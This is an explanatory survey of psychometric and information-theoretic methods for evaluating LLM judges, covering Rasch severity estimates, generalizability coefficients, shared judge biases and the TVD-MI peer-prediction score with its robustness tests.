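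Asking each question in a separate prompt lowered MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03, but changed the severities of six other models by 0.18 or less. Most of the shifts were towards flagging more readily.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, also found that judges checking AI responses against rules can change their verdict on one rule when the prompt includes others. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that a response encouraging a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the rule as part of OpenAI's full specification for its models. Such inconsistencies grew with the number of rules and were almost always towards leniency. Training the judge and clarifying the rules helped, but telling judges to reason in a structured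 way did not reliably help. In Rasch terms, a criterion's difficulty depends on which other criteria are in the prompt, so scores from prompts of different lengths are not on the same scale.

To test whether the LLMs were sensitive to the group a comment targeted, Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of LLM and group. They kept the comments' scores fixed at their human values, so the terms could reveal misfit but not absorb it into the scale, and adding them didn't break the Rasch rule against extra parameters. Of the 126 terms, 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. These terms compare LLMs with people, so they don't show which is biased.

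### Judges that agree but skip the middle of the scale

The thresholds should rise from one answer to the next, so that moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" takes more hatefulness than moving from "neither" to "agree". Suppose a question has three possible answers and θ − δ − α is 0. The model predicts the middle answer 58% of the time if the thresholds are −1 and 1, but only 16% of the time if they are reversed, to 1 and −1. With the reversed thresholds, the middle answer isn't the most likely one at any level of hatefulness, so the rater effectively uses the three-point scale as a two-point scale.

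In the fit based on LLM ratings alone, the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no consistent order. Yet the LLMs agreed well about violence on the set of 70 comments, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, compared with 0.697 for people. Raters can agree closely by choosing the same extreme answers, and agreement statistics don't show that the answers in between add little information. The usual remedy is to merge adjacent answers, as the corpus's creators had done with the human ratings. An evaluator who averages the raw numbers without merging answers treats each step on the scale as equally meaningful.

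### Summaries that are hard for different reasons

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) also applied the Rasch model to machine-written text in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using SummEval's 1,600 news summaries. Seventeen open-weight judges with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to these ratings and another to ratings from eight people.

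The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Using only the three expert raters and the seven largest judges raised the rank correlation to 0.69, so the weak overall correlation came partly from small judges and non-expert raters.

Cong and colleagues then asked whether people and LLMs found the same cases hard to judge. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute difference between the actual ratings and those the fitted model predicted. A large average means the ratings were unexpected even after allowing for quality, severity and criterion difficulty. The correlation between people and LLMs on this measure was 0.15. Even for the experts and the largest judges, the rank correlation was only 0.09.

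Some of this mismatch may be noise, because an average over three or eight raters is imprecise for any single case. But noise alone would not explain why the mismatch varied so much between criteria. By a common cut-off within each group, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for LLMs and 51% for people, compared with 35% and 57% of the coherence ratings. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reversing the scale changed most judges' scores least on consistency. Both results could be true if each judge applies a steady standard for consistency but the standards differ between judges.

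### Severity in essay scoring

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit that measured the halo effect in essay scores, shows how much a judge's severity matters when a score has consequences. Its 12 judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Mean difference from human score | Correlation with human score |
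|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, but all 12 correlations with human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 200 points from every score a judge gave would leave its correlation unchanged, so an evaluator who chose a judge by correlation would not learn how severe it was.

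Trained human raters differ much less than the model judges. On four sets of English essays with two human scores each, the two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. The standard deviation of the judges' averages was also 8 to 15 times that of the raters' averages, so the wider range isn't just a result of comparing 11 judges with two people.

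Subtracting each judge's average error on a set of human-scored essays corrects for its average severity. This reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160 when the set had 100 essays, and to 167 when it had only ten. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, including noise in the human scores.

The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting for the model's severity cut this figure to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed on the corrected score despite failing on the human one.

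A single correction per judge assumes that the judge is equally strict with good and bad essays. On the ENEM essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human rater scored too low by chance. The English essays have two human scores, so this problem can be avoided by using one to sort the essays and the other to measure the judges' errors. Measured this way, the judges still compressed the scale on two of the four English sets, but not on the third, and they showed the opposite pattern on the fourth.

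Severity also depends on the prompt. When the researcher reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order from lenient to strict (a rank correlation of 0.89). With a reworded English rubric, the correlation was only 0.56. A severity estimate therefore applies only to a particular combination of judge and prompt, and an evaluator who changes either one needs to estimate severity again.

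### How many prompts, models and runs

The Rasch model estimates how strict each judge is. Generalizability theory, another method from educational measurement, estimates how much each part of the procedure contributes to the variation in scores, and how many judges or prompts are needed to make the scores dependable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply generalizability theory to LLM judges.

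Suppose every response goes to every judge model under every prompt wording, with several runs each. An analyst splits the variance of the scores into components: real differences between responses (σ²ₚ), prompts that rank the responses differently (σ²ₚq), models that rank them differently (σ²ₚₘ), rankings specific to one combination of prompt and model (σ²ₚqₘ), and variation between runs (σ²ₑ). With n_q prompts, n_m models and n_r runs, the generalizability coefficient is:

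G = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₚq/n_q + σ²ₚₘ/n_m + σ²ₚqₘ/(n_q n_m) + σ²ₑ/(n_q n_m n_r))

A value of 1 means that another acceptable set of prompts and models would rank the responses the same way. Adding runs reduces only the last term. A stricter version of the coefficient, for uses such as pass marks, also counts differences in severity as error.

Kishore illustrates the method with simulated ratings of 120 messages written by English learners. Repeated runs of the same prompt and model agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94), but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was 0.74. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, while four calls split across two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

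Those figures depend on the variances Kishore chose for the simulation, but the essay audit measured actual variances. Among ENEM essays on the same topic, the variance was 13,716 for real differences between essays, 3,471 for judges ranking the essays differently and 1,877 for repeated runs. Differences in judge severity added 4,293. The table applies the formulas to these variances for one rubric wording.

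| Design | Ranking essays | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| One judge, five runs | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Five judges, one run each | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Asking five judges once each gives much more dependable scores than asking one judge five times. "Dependable" here means only that a different panel of LLMs would give similar scores. The individual judges' correlations with the human scores were no higher than 0.56.

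An analyst must decide whether to treat the chosen models as a sample of possible judges or as the complete instrument. In Kishore's simulation, four prompts and three models give a coefficient of 0.93 under the first choice and 0.98 under the second. The higher figure measures only how dependably the scores record those three models' judgments.

### Reliability figures from a single judge

Evaluators who have only one judge and one prompt sometimes calculate a reliability statistic from classical test theory, the older framework behind Cronbach's alpha. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows that this fails because, when the judge and prompt never vary, evaluators can't isolate the variance due to them, and the judge's errors are mixed with differences between the responses and between the questions.

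In the paper's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers for ten facts each. KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes/no verdicts, was 0.5223 for Haiku's judgments and 0.5231 for perfectly accurate ones, so the low value doesn't indicate a poor judge. In simulations with the error rate held at Haiku's 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

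Two other statistics, the dependability index Φ(λ) and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, can be mistaken for the accuracy of pass/fail decisions. Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, while Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether a response would still pass with a different sample of checklist questions. For the perfect verdicts, Φ(λ) was between 0.54 and 0.68, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85.

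The paper recommends publishing any such coefficient with the spread of the scores and the value the coefficient takes on error-free labels. It also recommends reporting the judge's two error rates. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the facts that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist questions accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so the evaluator knows which questions to rewrite.

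### A model that adapts to the data

The UK AI Security Institute's framework takes the opposite approach to Rasch practice. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect, to evaluate AI systems and their graders at the same time. A hidden score φ determines how likely each rating is:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system + β₃ × grader × system

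In a simple comparison, "grader" is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for a human, and "system" is +1 for system A and −1 for system B. The difference in leniency between the judge and the human, averaged over the two systems, is 2β₁. The interaction β₃ shows whether the judge favours one system more than the human does, so it can reveal self-preference. An analyst can add terms for answer length or individual questions. The fit also estimates cutpoints, similar to the Rasch thresholds, that turn φ into ratings.

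The analyst fits several versions and prefers the one that best predicts ratings left out of the fit. Unlike a Rasch practitioner, the analyst keeps adding terms as long as they improve the predictions. This describes a judge with many biases better, but it can leave the evaluator without a single answer about quality. If β₂ is 0.2 and β₃ is 0.3, the judge puts A ahead by 2 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0, while the human puts A behind by 0.2. The regression measures this disagreement precisely, but someone still has to decide which grader to trust. A strict Rasch practitioner would treat the disagreement as a reason not to put the two systems on one scale yet.

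Dubois and colleagues illustrate all of this with simulated data, which shows that the method can recover known biases but not how large those biases are in practice. In use, the two traditions are closer than their principles suggest. Sachdeva and Boudol added terms for targeted groups that are the same kind of interaction as β₃, but they used them to diagnose the raters and did not change the comments' scores.

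### A bias that every judge shares

All these methods learn about judges from their differences, so they can't detect an error that every judge makes. The Rasch equation shows this directly. Adding the same constant c to every text's quality and every judge's severity changes no prediction:

(θ + c) − (α + c) = θ − α

Ratings from LLMs alone therefore can't show whether the whole panel is too strict or too lenient. Sachdeva and Boudol could compare the LLMs' severity with that of humans only because they had fixed the comments' scores at values from human ratings. They found that all nine LLMs flagged comments more readily than the median human.

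A constant shift doesn't affect rankings, but a shared bias that varies between texts does. If every judge adds b points for each extra hundred words, the model will estimate each text's quality as θ + b × length, where θ is its true quality and length is in hundreds of words. The judges will agree and the model will fit well, even though its quality estimates include the length bonus.

Kishore built such a bias into the simulated ratings. The LLM score, averaged over four prompts and three models, had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the average human rating, so it passed every standard check. But for each standard deviation of extra length, the LLM score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human score, on a scale from 0 to 5. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between LLM and human scores with the length of the response. That test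 requires human ratings, and someone must already suspect that length affects the scores.

Shared training is one likely source of such biases. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had LLMs rate the persuasiveness of arguments from a set of 27,756. Bare assertions that agreed with the models' trained beliefs scored higher than well-made arguments against those beliefs, even when the prompt told the judge to consider only the rhetoric. Zahraei and colleagues also reproduced the bias by training a model on a fictional character, which is good evidence that training can cause it. If developers train their models towards similar beliefs, a panel of judges from different companies could share this bias.

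The character that developers give a model can also affect how it scores. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) compared models trained to have different characters and found that they scored identical stories differently. They only slightly favoured stories written by models with their own character or from their own model family. A general shift in a judge's scores would appear in a Rasch model as severity, and favouritism would appear as an interaction between judge and writer. But if every judge on the panel had the same character, neither effect would be visible without ratings from outside the panel.

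*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives a possible example of a bias shared by real judges. In the study, 25 LLMs completed a questionnaire about their own behaviour, then gave a total of 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Each of three LLM judges rated every answer except those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers.

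One of the five traits was responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. On this trait, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain most of the gap, since correcting for noise in both measures raises the correlation with human ratings only to 0.26. The correlation with the judges' ratings also remained after controlling for length and formatting. The judges' ratings and the models' self-descriptions may therefore reflect a shared idea of a good assistant that people don't hold.

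The evidence is suggestive at best. The pattern appeared for only one trait, and the difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04), without correction for multiple comparisons. The judges and people also agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59. If a single common factor explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

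Still, the result shows how validating a questionnaire only against LLM judges can mislead. An evaluator who did so here would have concluded that models describe their responsiveness fairly accurately. Adding judges with the same bias would not have helped, and high agreement between them would have made the conclusion seem more reliable.

Human ratings can expose such a bias, but they can also introduce one. If people reward form over substance, as MT-Bench's human voters may have done, anchoring a scale to their ratings will build that preference into the measure of quality.

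## Scoring shared information instead of quality

Human and LLM raters can share a bias because both give an opinion of how good a text is. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, instead use the model as a critic that decides whether two answers could have come from the same source, such as the same news article. The model does not judge which answer is better.

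Total variation distance mutual information (TVD-MI) gives an answer a high score if a critic can reliably match it with other answers about the same source. To compute the score, an evaluator needs several answers about each source, but no reference answers or human labels.

### Paying for reports that no one can check

The idea comes from peer prediction, a branch of economics that studies how to reward honest reports when no one can check them against the truth. Paying people simply for agreeing with each other can reward false reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. After a bad experience, a buyer can work out that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good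 one, so if she is paid for agreeing, she should report a good experience.

Their solution turns each buyer's report into a forecast of the next buyer's report and pays the buyer according to the forecast's accuracy. A report of a bad experience becomes a forecast that the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one, while a report of a good experience becomes a forecast of 71%. If the payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, a buyer who had a bad experience earns −0.69 on average by being honest and −0.75 by lying. However, whoever sets the payments must know these probabilities in advance.

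*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) largely avoids this requirement for yes/no questions by using many tasks. Its scoring method rewards two workers for agreeing on the same task, then subtracts the rate at which their answers to different tasks agree. Two workers who call every picture "clean" agree 100% of the time on both the same picture and different ones, so they earn nothing. Two workers who examine the pictures might agree 85% of the time on the same picture and 50% on different ones, so they earn the difference, 0.35.

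*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) explains why such payments work. An honest report contains everything the worker knows about the task, and distorting it can only lose information. A payment based on how much information two reports share therefore rewards honesty.

### Shared information as a gap between distributions

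Let X and Y be answers from two writers. P(x, y) is the probability of a particular pair of answers when both concern the same source. P(x)P(y) is the probability of that pair when the sources are independent. If the two are always equal, one answer reveals nothing about the other. The f-mutual information measures how far apart they are:

I_f(X; Y) = Σ P(x)P(y) × f( P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) )

Here f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, in units called nats. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation version:

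I_TV(X; Y) = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|

Suppose every source is about either sport or politics, with equal probability, and each answer contains only the topic. When two answers share a source, both are "sport" half the time and both are "politics" half the time. When the sources are independent, each of the four combinations has probability ¼. All four probabilities differ by ¼ between the two cases, so I_TV is ½ × 4 × ¼ = 0.5. If each answer instead identified one of 100 equally likely sources, I_TV would be 0.99. The Shannon values for the two examples are 0.69 and 4.6 nats. Total variation can't exceed 1, while Shannon information has no upper limit.

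Kong and Schoenebeck showed that the payment in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, averaged over many tasks, equals I_TV when both workers are honest and tend to be right. TVD-MI extends this from yes/no answers to free text.

### From a critic's verdicts to a score

No one can add up a sum over every possible pair of texts, so Robertson and Koyejo estimate it with a critic. The critic sees matched pairs, in which both answers concern the same source, and mismatched pairs, in which they don't. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the distributions of the two kinds of pair, and let A be the set of pairs that the critic labels "same". The true-positive rate (TPR) is then P⁺(A), and the true-negative rate (TNR) is 1 − P⁻(A). It follows that:

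TPR + TNR − 1 = P⁺(A) − P⁻(A) ≤ I_TV

The inequality holds because each distribution adds up to 1. Some pairs are more likely under P⁺ and others under P⁻, and the two total excesses are equal, so half the sum of absolute differences is the total excess of P⁺. A perfect critic captures all of this excess by saying "same" for exactly the pairs that are more likely under P⁺. Any other critic misses some of the excess or includes pairs that reduce it, so its score is a lower bound on the shared information. The score is the critic's Youden's J, which also appears in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

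Suppose the critic labels 85 of 100 matched pairs and 20 of 100 mismatched pairs "same". The score is 0.85 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.65. If the writers then add generic filler that makes all the answers look more alike, and the critic labels 10 more pairs of each kind "same", the score stays at 0.65 (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), whereas a judge biased toward longer answers would have raised its ratings.

The filler's effect on the score cancels only if it changes both counts equally. If the filler raised the matched count to 100 and the mismatched count to 40, the score would fall to 0.60. Filler that somehow helped the critic more on matched pairs would raise the score.

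Robertson and Koyejo had the critic choose one of three labels: "significant gain", "little gain" or "no gain". Any fixed conversion of these labels to numbers between 0 and 1 gives a lower bound on I_TV, but the score depends on the number assigned to "little gain".

### Why rewording can't raise the true score

The data-processing inequality is the method's main theoretical protection against manipulation. Let θ(X) be any altered version of answer X that a writer produces from X alone, possibly with some randomness. Then:

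I_f(θ(X); Y) ≤ I_f(X; Y)

Suppose the score is based on total variation and some critic could reach 0.7 on the altered answers. An evaluator with the original answers could alter them the same way, run the same critic and also reach 0.7. The best critic for the original answers therefore does at least as well as the best critic for the altered ones.

The inequality covers padding, changes of tone, new formatting and deletions, as long as the writer doesn't look at the source again. It doesn't cover a writer who adds new facts from the source, copies another answer or agrees on a secret code with another writer.

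Scoring shared information also doesn't guarantee that the most informative answer is true. A reviewer who recommends rejecting every good paper and accepting every bad one conveys as much information as an honest reviewer, because a reader who knew the verdicts were reversed could switch them back. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that, without advance knowledge of the probabilities, no payment scheme that makes honesty optimal can pay strictly more for honesty than for every consistent relabelling of this kind. An actual critic might notice that the two reviewers contradict each other, but the theorem doesn't depend on that.

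A further gap separates the true information from a particular critic's estimate. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, show how large the effect of this gap can be. If the average score is always within ε of the true information, for original and altered answers alike, then:

average score after the change ≤ average score before it + 2ε

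If ε is 0.05, rewording could raise the average score by up to 0.10 without adding any information. Xu, Lu and colleagues call the condition on ε strong, because the critic must remain accurate on unusual texts written to fool it.

*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) explains that honesty is optimal if the payment is an unbiased estimate of mutual information. But *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that estimates based on counting how often each pair of answers occurs are biased. Earlier peer-prediction schemes that use such estimates guarantee honesty only as the number of questions approaches infinity. TVD-MI doesn't count answers, but it depends on the critic's accuracy.

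### How much information a sample can certify

Robertson and Koyejo's main theorem concerns a different problem, which is how much shared information an evaluator can certify from N pairs of answers. To certify a value means to give a lower bound that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of answers. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, this lower bound can't exceed:

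f(M)/M + (1 − 1/M) × f(0), where M = 2kN²

Here k is any positive whole number. A larger k makes the statement more certain but raises the ceiling. Substituting the two choices of f gives a ceiling of 1 − 1/M for total variation and ln M for Shannon information.

With N = 100 and k = 20, M is 400,000. The ceiling for total variation is then 0.9999975, almost the maximum of 1. The ceiling for Shannon information is 12.9 nats, and two long texts could share far more. Raising the Shannon ceiling to 100 nats would take about 8 × 10²⁰ pairs.

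The proof constructs a second distribution that the evaluator can't tell apart from the real one. It keeps the kN² most common pairs of answers and replaces the rest with kN² equally likely pairs. A sample of N pairs will probably contain no rare pair twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same under both distributions. But the second distribution has at most M possible pairs, which limits how much information the two answers in a pair can share. An evaluator who certified more than this limit would be wrong whenever the second distribution was the true one.

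The argument extends a result from *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, in which McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a ceiling of 2 ln N + 5 for Shannon information.

The theorem gives only upper bounds and doesn't show that any method can reach them. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a bound just below 1 rules out almost nothing. The theorem also applies only to methods that use how often pairs recur and ignore what the texts say, so it doesn't cover a critic, which reads the texts.

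A simpler and better argument for TVD-MI is that the score is a difference between two proportions, so its sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the earlier example, 100 independent pairs of each kind give a 95% interval of about 0.65 ± 0.11.

A worst-case result is also weak evidence about typical data, which may look nothing like the distribution in the proof. McAllester and Stratos suggest that estimators without guarantees can work well in practice. An evaluator who only wants to rank answers may not need a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose one such estimator, difference of entropies, which estimates Shannon information from the probabilities a language model assigns to a text.

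### Ten tasks and about thirty ways of answering

Robertson and Koyejo tested TVD-MI on two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and a set of peer reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR. For each source, they had GPT-4o-mini write answers under about 30 sets of instructions. The "good faith" instructions were to answer accurately, sometimes in an unusual style such as poetry. The "problematic" ones were to distort the source or make minimal effort. One was to change numbers and places subtly, and another was to hint at conspiracies that weren't in the article.

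GPT-4o-mini also served as the critic for TVD-MI and as an ordinary judge that chose the better of two answers, with or without seeing the original material. The experiment included difference of entropies and an earlier peer-prediction method called GPPM, which are both measures based on Shannon information.

The table shows an effect size and an AUC (area under the curve) for each task. The effect size is the difference in average score between good-faith and problematic answers, divided by its standard deviation. The researchers had set 0.5 as the threshold for success. The AUC is the probability that a pair of good-faith answers scores higher than a pair containing one good-faith and one problematic answer, so 0.5 is chance. "Source" means the judge saw the original material.

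| Task | TVD-MI, effect size | Judge with source, effect size | Judge without source, effect size | TVD-MI, AUC | Judge with source, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 (translation) | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.24 | 0.710 | 0.654 |
| Opus Books (translation) | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 | 0.703 | 0.743 |
| SamSum (dialogues) | 6.14 | 2.70 | 0.54 | 0.754 | 0.655 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
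| Multi-News (news) | 6.55 | 4.06 | 0.54 | 0.755 | 0.726 |
| BillSum (legislation) | 5.91 | 4.23 | 0.16 | 0.732 | 0.675 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 5.87 | 3.55 | 0.72 | 0.762 | 0.686 |
| Reddit TIFU (anecdotes) | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 | 0.772 | 0.655 |
| XSum (news) | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 | 0.767 | 0.645 |
| ICLR (peer reviews) | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 | 0.544 | 0.483 |

TVD-MI passed the threshold on all ten tasks, with an average effect size of 5.3 according to the paper's table (the text gives 5.20). Without the source, the judge passed on only four tasks, although the text gives six. It preferred the problematic answers on three tasks. With the source, it passed on nine.

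An effect size above 5 is compatible with an AUC of about 0.73 because the effect size compares averages over whole groups of answers, in which much of the noise cancels. If it compared individual answers, two bell curves that far apart would hardly overlap, and the AUC would be close to 1. The AUC shows how well the method separates individual pairs, so it is a better guide for an evaluator who has to decide about a single answer.

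TVD-MI did best when the source was about 11 times as long as the answer, although the researchers had expected all the information measures to work steadily less well as answers became shorter relative to their sources. Their explanation is that translations of the same sentence are nearly alike, while very condensed answers vary too much. They preregistered their plans but later expanded the experiment from three tasks to ten, merged four categories of answer into two and added the AUC analysis.

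### How much the question matters

Robertson and Koyejo conclude that the choice of question matters more than the sophistication of the model, because GPT-4o-mini did much better as a critic than as a judge. The comparison with the judge that lacked the source supports this only weakly. That judge saw two answers and a general task description, so an invented detail could look like a useful addition. The critic didn't see the source either, but the evaluator computed the score using knowledge of which answers shared a source.

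The judge that sees the source is a fairer comparison for TVD-MI. It had a larger effect size than TVD-MI on Opus Books and PubMed, and a higher AUC on Opus Books. When the researchers repeated these two tasks on smaller samples with Llama 3.3 70B as both critic and judge, the judge with the source again had the larger effect size, 4.74 to 1.85 on Opus Books and 9.68 to 6.71 on PubMed. Comparing numerical representations of the two texts, without a critic, gave an effect size of 2.23 on Opus Books, so TVD-MI showed no advantage there.

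Measuring shared information isn't enough by itself, either. The GPT-4o-mini judge that saw the source had a larger effect size than GPPM on eight of the ten tasks and than difference of entropies on nine. The advantage is specific to TVD-MI. The Shannon measures used Llama's word probabilities, while TVD-MI used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from total variation and how much from the different model and prompt.

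On CNN/Daily Mail, TVD-MI also barely separated summaries with hints of conspiracy, which scored 0.623, from summaries written by people, which scored 0.636. Summaries with altered facts scored much lower, at 0.371. The conspiracy summaries may have kept most of the article's facts and added insinuations, so that the critic could still match them to their source. The ordinary judge did worse, giving the conspiracy summaries 0.703 and the human ones 0.234 even when it had the article.

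On the ICLR papers, TVD-MI ranked human reviews (0.818) below both low-effort reviews by GPT-4o-mini (0.894) and reviews with falsified results (0.893). Almost all the other reviews came from GPT-4o-mini, so a review by a human who noticed different things would have had less information in common with them.

Both models in these experiments date from 2024, and newer ones may be better judges and critics. Xu, Lu and colleagues have since tested TVD-MI on seven other collections of text.

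### Surface attacks on one dataset

The researchers tested resistance to manipulation only on the Reddit anecdotes. They changed the case of every fifth character, replaced the formatting with tags, added a run of X characters, or inserted short markers at regular intervals. The table compares TVD-MI with the judge that had the source.

| Change to the answers | TVD-MI, effect size | Judge, effect size | TVD-MI, AUC | Judge, AUC |
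|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.772 | 0.655 |
| Letter case | 4.97 | 1.61 | 0.707 | 0.598 |
| Format tags | 5.89 | 2.80 | 0.745 | 0.667 |
| Padding | 6.79 | 2.69 | 0.759 | 0.649 |
| Inserted markers | 5.33 | 0.63 | 0.714 | 0.536 |

TVD-MI's effect size fell by 1.48 on average, about twice the judge's fall of 0.77, but this was a smaller share of its starting value (21% compared with 29%). Its AUC stayed above the judge's throughout. The judge without the source had an effect size of only 0.05 before the attacks, so its AUCs of between 0.456 and 0.505 under attack aren't evidence that the attacks broke it.

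Robertson and Koyejo write that the theorem correctly predicts which measures are most robust, but the results are mixed. Difference of entropies, a Shannon measure, lost most of its effect size, as they expected. The effect size of GPPM, also a Shannon measure, fell by only 0.19, much less than TVD-MI's, though GPPM's AUC was lower than TVD-MI's under every attack.

TVD-MI's raw scores also rose under all four attacks, by 0.03 to 0.11, although the answers had not become more informative about the anecdotes. The inserted markers and format tags depended on the context, so answers to the same source may have received matching ones. Those answers would then share new information, and the inequality would allow a rise. Changing the letter case adds no information, so the 0.07 rise under that attack must come from the critic's imperfect estimates.

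These cosmetic changes were applied in the same way to every answer. No writer in the experiment saw its score and adjusted its answers to raise it.

### Detail that identifies the source but doesn't help

The most serious weakness that Robertson and Koyejo concede is that the score rewards shared detail even when it is useless. A writer can return to the source and add as many specific facts as possible, whether or not anyone needs them. Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot whether the museum is open on Monday, and the chatbot adds the street address, the café menu and the names of six exhibitions. A critic could more easily match this reply with any other answer that mentioned one of those details, so the score would rise even though the visitor now has to search the reply for the opening hours.

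The data-processing inequality doesn't apply here, because the chatbot has added information from the source. The score's upper limit of 1 doesn't solve the problem either, because a small rise can change a ranking. The researchers did not test this kind of attack, but suggest that preventing it would take task-specific rules, a more discerning critic or a separate check on quality.

Shared errors have the same effect as shared detail. If two chatbots misread the museum's website and both give eleven as the opening time, their mistake helps the critic match their answers. A third chatbot that correctly says ten will match them less well. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the method measures information shared with other answers, not correctness. Adding more models doesn't fix this if they all make the same mistake.

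They also name two practical limits. Peer reviews contain so little of the original paper that no method in the experiment separated good reviews from bad ones well. The critic relies on what it learned in training, so it may fail on unfamiliar subjects. They recommend using TVD-MI alongside expert judgment, not by itself as a ranking method.

### Filling in missing scores

TVD-MI also requires many comparisons. With 30 answers, comparing every pair in both orders takes 870 for each source. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) tried to predict the full set of scores from a subset, using item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model.

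Let s_ij be the TVD-MI score of writer i on source j, averaged over comparisons with all the other writers. The model is:

s_ij = θ_i − b_j

Here θ_i is the writer's ability and b_j is the source's difficulty. A Rasch model applies this subtraction to log-odds, whereas Robertson applies it directly to the scores, which statisticians call an identity link. The fit minimises squared errors and keeps predictions between −1 and 1. If writer A scores 0.6 on one source and 0.4 on another, and writer B scores 0.3 on the first, the model predicts 0.1 for B on the second.

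An evaluator can test this assumption before relying on it. If it holds, the gap between any two writers' scores should be the same on any two sources. In three of the ten tasks, the median difference between the two gaps was between 0.08 and 0.15, compared with a standard deviation of 0.31 for the scores. But one difference in 20 exceeded about 0.5, so some writers did unusually well or badly on particular sources.

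On PubMed, Robertson fitted the model to 33% of the scores and used it to predict scores left out of the fit. The typical error was 0.117, compared with 0.111 when the model was fitted to 80% of the scores. The two fits ranked the writers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.972.

Robertson describes this as a threefold reduction in evaluations, but the number of critic calls may fall by less. Each writer's score is an average over comparisons with every other writer. If an evaluator chose a third of the scores at random and each comparison counted toward both writers' scores, computing the chosen scores would still take about 56% of the comparisons.

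The evidence for the identity link over the usual logistic one is also weak. Robertson reports that the logistic transformation makes the discrepancies several times larger. But it also stretches the scale, doubling small differences near zero, so the discrepancies would grow even if the pattern stayed the same. On PubMed, logistic Rasch models predicted missing scores almost as accurately as identity-link models (error of 0.123 versus 0.121) and separated faithful from problematic writers slightly better (AUC of 0.983 versus 0.967).

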